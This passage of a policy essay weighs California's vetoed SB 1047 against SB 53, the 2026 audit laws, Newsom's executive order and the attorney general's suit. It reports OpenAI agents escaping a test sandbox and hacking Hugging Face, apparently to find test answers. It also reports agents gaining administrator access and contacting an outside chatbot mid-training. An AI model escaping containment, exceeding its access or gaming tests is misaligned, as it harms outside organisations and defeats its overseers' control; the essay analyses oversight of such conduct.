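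New York and Colorado are the closest comparisons, and they suggest different answers. New York's move toward SB 53 suggests that a stricter California law might have led other states to adopt stricter rules. Colorado passed its law early, but the law drew lawsuits and the state replaced it with a milder one before it could serve as a model. Colorado's experience is a poor guide to what would have happened to SB 1047, because its law regulated the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing and credit, and the state had neither an economy as large as California's nor the largest AI companies.

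## What did the AI incidents of 2026 do to the case for waiting?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into another company. No one has reported a death, or damage close to the $500 million at which a cyberattack would have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047. But in 2024 opponents of the bill had called the dangers it addressed theoretical, and Newsom had spoken of weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. After July, the risk that an AI system might attack outsiders without instructions to do so was no longer hypothetical.

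### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to the Associated Press, it disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own AI was responsible.

OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. The test was supposed to run in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The investigators believed the agents had guessed that the platform might hold the answers to the test and went looking for them instead of solving the problem.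 The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

In August OpenAI said several models had taken part, mainly an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. It called the attack a "warning shot".

Other cases came out over the following months. California's later complaint against OpenAI describes incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. Agents from Anthropic had also left their test environments and attacked outside organizations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions apparent attempts by people to make biological weapons with AI products.

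### One attack under three sets of rules

The Hugging Face attack is a useful test case because it involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The comparison below assumes that at least one of the models was large enough for each law to cover it.

Only some of SB 1047's rules would have applied to a research model in testing. Developers would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity and a shutdown capability before training began, and would have had to report incidents whether or not the model had been released. But the bill's strictest rule, the ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, had an exception for training and evaluation. It would not have applied to this test, so OpenAI could lawfully have tested a model that was too dangerous to release. The exception was sensible, since a company cannot learn what a model can do without testing it.

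The cybersecurity duty would not clearly have helped either, because it was meant to protect the model from intruders, and the July intrusion was carried out by the model itself. A careful developer might have covered containment in its safety protocol, but the bill did not specify how to keep a model inside a test environment.

SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to report the attack to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it, if the attack met the bill's definition of a safety incident. The attack fits two of the events listed in that definition well: a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, and the failure of important controls. But the event also had to demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed a risk without adding to it. The attorney general could have answered that hundreds of agents loose on the internet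 with stolen credentials added to the risk while they were running. The second argument seems better, though a court might have disagreed.

Under SB 53, the law in force, OpenAI probably had no duty to report the attack. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking skill, so the exclusion might not have applied. But escaping through a technical weakness is not obviously deception. In September, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) proposed updating the definition to include incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack", which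 suggests that Newsom's office thought the existing definition missed it.

The third text is a set of recommendations that a state panel produced in November 2026. They have no legal force, so the table's last column shows what would have applied if the Legislature had already adopted them.

| | SB 1047, if signed | SB 53, in force | November 2026 recommendations, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the attack reportable? | Probably, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Probably not | Very likely, under a wider definition |
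| How soon? | 72 hours | 15 days, if it had qualified | 48 hours |
| Was an outside audit due by July 2026? | The yearly duty had begun, but the first audit might not have been finished | No | Yes, with testing during training and development |
| Did the developer need to be able to shut the model down? | Yes | No | Yes, and it would have had to demonstrate this |

SB 1047 would have required developers to retain an auditor each year "beginning January 1, 2026", but a company could have complied by hiring one in the autumn. Even an audit finished by July would have checked compliance with the bill, and might not have covered the sandbox.

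A shutdown capability also does little unless someone notices the problem and uses it. California's complaint describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

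There is no good reason to think SB 1047 would have prevented the July attack, but it would probably have given the state an earlier and fuller account. How much earlier is uncertain, because the bill's 72-hour reporting period would have started only when OpenAI learned of the incident. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

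### Incidents the public had not heard about

By the time California sued OpenAI in November, the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents. The complaint says it had told investigators about more than 80. These were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the figures. But if they are right, OpenAI knew of more than 50 incidents it had not made public.

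This matters more to the argument about waiting than the attack does. SB 53 was supposed to produce the evidence that Newsom had found missing in 2024. A yearly count of how often developers lose control of their agents would have been the kind of data a trajectory analysis needs. California had a reporting law throughout 2026 but apparently still needed an investigation to get that number. Large developers did have to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, but those summaries are not logs of what went wrong.

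Defenders of the veto can also find some support in these events. SB 1047 focused on whether a model was safe to release, and the worst publicly known incident happened before release. Lawmakers who regulate a technology early will sometimes target the wrong stage of its development.

But an extra year of study did not solve this problem. SB 53 also lacked a rule on containing models in tests, and it defined a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Lawmakers had included a broader rule in the July 2025 draft, but they gave it up to get a bill that the governor would sign and the industry could accept.

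### Auditors that nobody has to hire

Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI in September 2026. He signed one of them, Senator McNerney's SB 813, on 9 September, according to Mondaq (2026). It concerns independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety and recommend ways to reduce the risks they find. The law directs the Government Operations Agency to decide what qualifications and independence these organizations must have.

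AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry for people and firms that audit AI systems for compliance with state law. Auditors must register before they offer or carry out the audits the bill covers. From 2029, they must also meet standards on independence and transparency and keep their records for at least ten years.

CalMatters pointed out that neither law requires an AI developer to hire anyone, so a company that expects an unflattering assessment can choose not to get one. SB 1047 had nearly the opposite problem, because its compulsory audits could have started before the state had binding rules for auditors.

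The newer order of steps is defensible. It makes sense to decide who may be an auditor before requiring anyone to use one, because a compulsory audit is of little use if the firm doing it is unqualified or not independent. That would have been a good reason to delay the audit requirement in 2024 while the state built up the profession. But California did not start that work then. The Legislature passed both bills on auditors nearly two years after the veto, although SB 53 could have included the same groundwork in 2025.

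OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two laws, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan. OpenAI had only recently changed its position.

### What Newsom ordered on 18 September

Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up both laws. The order requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry of auditors by 1 December 2027. He said the December deadline brought oversight of auditors forward by a year.

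The order also gave the agency until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, with help from the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. Newsom wanted advice on four proposals:

- placing independent verification organizations inside the laboratories of large developers, for periodic audits and tests;
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file;
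- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outside checks that it still works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control.

The order did not itself require a kill switch, as Asianet Newsable (2026) noted. Newsom asked whether each proposal was technically feasible and likely to work. He also admitted that the term kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

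Newsom set a faster pace in 2026 than he had in 2024. In 2024 he promised to move "thoughtfully — and swiftly" but set no deadline, and the working group took about nine months. In 2026 he promised to act "thoughtfully but with urgent velocity" and gave the agency 59 days. "The stakes are too high to wait or delay action," his office said in a press release.

Newsom's standard of evidence had changed too. The order bases its case for new rules on events that had already happened and on the calls for regulation that followed, some from AI executives. It does not request a trajectory analysis. Newsom could fairly say that this was consistent with the veto, in which he had refused to wait for a major catastrophe, because he responded after the agents had caused alarm but no catastrophe. But he could not have known in 2024 that the first serious warning would be mild.

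He also dropped his complaint about size again. The on-site audits would apply to "large frontier developers", which SB 53 defines by computation and revenue.

Senator Scott Wiener praised Newsom for the order and said he was glad that "the strong AI safety framework I laid out in 2024" was still guiding policy. His claim had some basis, since SB 1047 would have required outside audits, a shutdown capability and broader incident reporting, and Newsom was now asking experts about all three.

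### Which recommendations revive SB 1047?

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, the deadline, and Newsom released it two days later. Four outside experts, none of whom had led the 2025 working group, advised on it: Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

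The table compares their main proposals with the vetoed bill, using the accounts in CalMatters and Random Lengths News.

| Recommendation | What SB 1047 had | Revival or new? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers demonstrate that they can shut models down | A required shutdown capability | Revival, with proof added |
| Critical incidents reported within 48 hours | 72 hours | Revival, with less time |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees | Protection for employees and contractors | Mostly revival |
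| Independent testing through training, development and deployment | A yearly audit of compliance | Goes further |
| State licenses for auditors, which it can revoke | Rules for auditors, but no accreditation | Goes further |
| Baseline safety standards set by the state | Each developer's own protocol, with state guidance | Goes further |
| Emergency shutdown orders from state officials | Injunctions from a court | Goes further |
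| Limits on using AI to design AI | Nothing comparable | New |

The emergency power is the largest step beyond the bill. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge before a developer had to stop. The recommendations would let state officials order a halt themselves if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer would have to ask a court to suspend it.

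The panel put limits on this power. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and cancel the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then have to investigate what happened and update its safety guidance. CalMatters described the power as being for cases where a company refuses to act.

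An emergency order would probably not have helped in July, because the recorded activity lasted from 9 to 13 July and Hugging Face did not disclose the intrusion until 16 July. Even with a 48-hour reporting deadline, a company that discovers an attack late can meet the deadline after the attack has ended. An emergency order would be more useful against a danger that lasts for weeks, such as a model that keeps escaping while its developer insists on finishing a training run.

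State standards would revive the argument that the science is too immature. In 2024 Anthropic feared that the state would lock in the wrong practices, and SB 1047 partly avoided that risk by letting each developer write its own protocol. The panel would have the state set the baseline and licensed verifiers turn it into tests. The tests could then change faster than the law, but someone would still have to decide what counts as passing. Lofgren complained in 2024 that nobody knew, and the incidents of 2026 did not settle the question. They did show that models could do harm outside a test, which is a reason to accept imperfect standards sooner.

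The limits on AI that designs AI address the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which a model creates its own successor without human input. The state could cap the practice, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. SB 1047 had no similar provisions. The disclosure rule would be useful even to someone who opposes a cap, because a rising share of automated research may be an early sign of faster progress. The rule also comes closer to the data Newsom demanded in 2024 than anything in SB 53 does.

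CalMatters' list does not include an important part of SB 1047, the duty to take reasonable care, with liability for failing to do so. It also has no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Binding state standards might serve some of the same purposes, depending on what happens to a developer that fails to meet them.

### Supporters and doubters

Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the report's treatment of independent evaluation, though he did not endorse every proposal. He had already supported outside evaluation in a report he signed as a co-leader of Newsom's earlier working group.

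By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they would accept third-party monitoring. Anthropic backed a Massachusetts Senate bill that would require independent evaluations of models every four months, but OpenAI backed only a narrower version.

Some doubts concern whether outside evaluators can be independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, because evaluators want the companies to keep working with them. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers, so that companies could not choose their own. It also proposed a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster.

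The Axios article that Ya Libnan republished was more skeptical of Newsom. It described California as "largely aligned with the frontier AI labs it is regulating" and noted that the companies were already working toward something like a kill switch. It also linked the order to the 2028 presidential race, which Newsom was expected to enter. Political ambition doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it could also explain why he changed his mind, alongside the evidence, since public alarm had made a cautious position more politically damaging.

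Others think the panel's report is too narrow because it deals only with catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, lost jobs and harm to children. Lofgren had made a similar criticism of SB 1047. Some of the report's coauthors replied to its critics that testing models for other harms will be easier once the state has qualified auditors for catastrophic risk.

In an essay quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki favored spreading AI widely so that society could adapt to it. They compared AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving. This view is reasonable for products that people use, but it does not fit the July attack well, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that outsiders had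 never seen and so had no chance to adapt to.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI without waiting for a new law. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, the day the recommendations were due. His office had opened an investigation in September, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reported that the office was also examining Anthropic.

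Bonta claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and by allowing its agents into other organizations' systems without permission. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society.

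The nuisance claim looks harder to prove because Hugging Face reported limited damage and the state must rely heavily on harm that might still happen. The claim about misleading statements depends on more ordinary evidence, since Bonta can compare OpenAI's assurances of strict controls and constant oversight with the company's own records of what the agents did. OpenAI says it has investigated openly, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with his office.

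The state wants an injunction, profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, though a court could count violations quite differently. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, but the state would have had to prove more.

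The lawsuit gives some support to the 2024 view that existing law was enough, because the state found grounds to sue without SB 1047 and without relying on a new duty in SB 53. But the lawsuit came four months after the attack and followed a subpoena. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked for an auditor's unredacted report at any time after the audit was finished. A law that lets the state sue after an attack is also a weak substitute for one that makes a company show its precautions in advance.

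Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He meant that OpenAI could have foreseen it, because the company knew that its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed. That does not mean Newsom could have foreseen it two years earlier. But Bonta also noted that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so the industry already knew of the general danger in 2024.

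### After 7 December

The Legislature must act before any of the main recommendations can bind developers. In September, Newsom suggested a special session on AI. CalMatters' November report on the recommendations doesn't mention one, which suggests he had not called it by then. The report says only that legislators can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, three years after most of SB 1047 would have. Legislators can make a law take effect immediately by passing it as an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote. They did this in 2026 with SB 1000, a law on AI transparency.

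Newsom will almost certainly have left office before a bill based on the recommendations is ready to sign, so the decision will fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes over in January. Becerra said he would work quickly with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Those are two of the main proposals, but his statement, as CalMatters quoted it, did not mention compulsory independent testing. He supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign.

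Legislators will also need someone new to lead the effort, because Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. He has promised to introduce an AI safety bill there.
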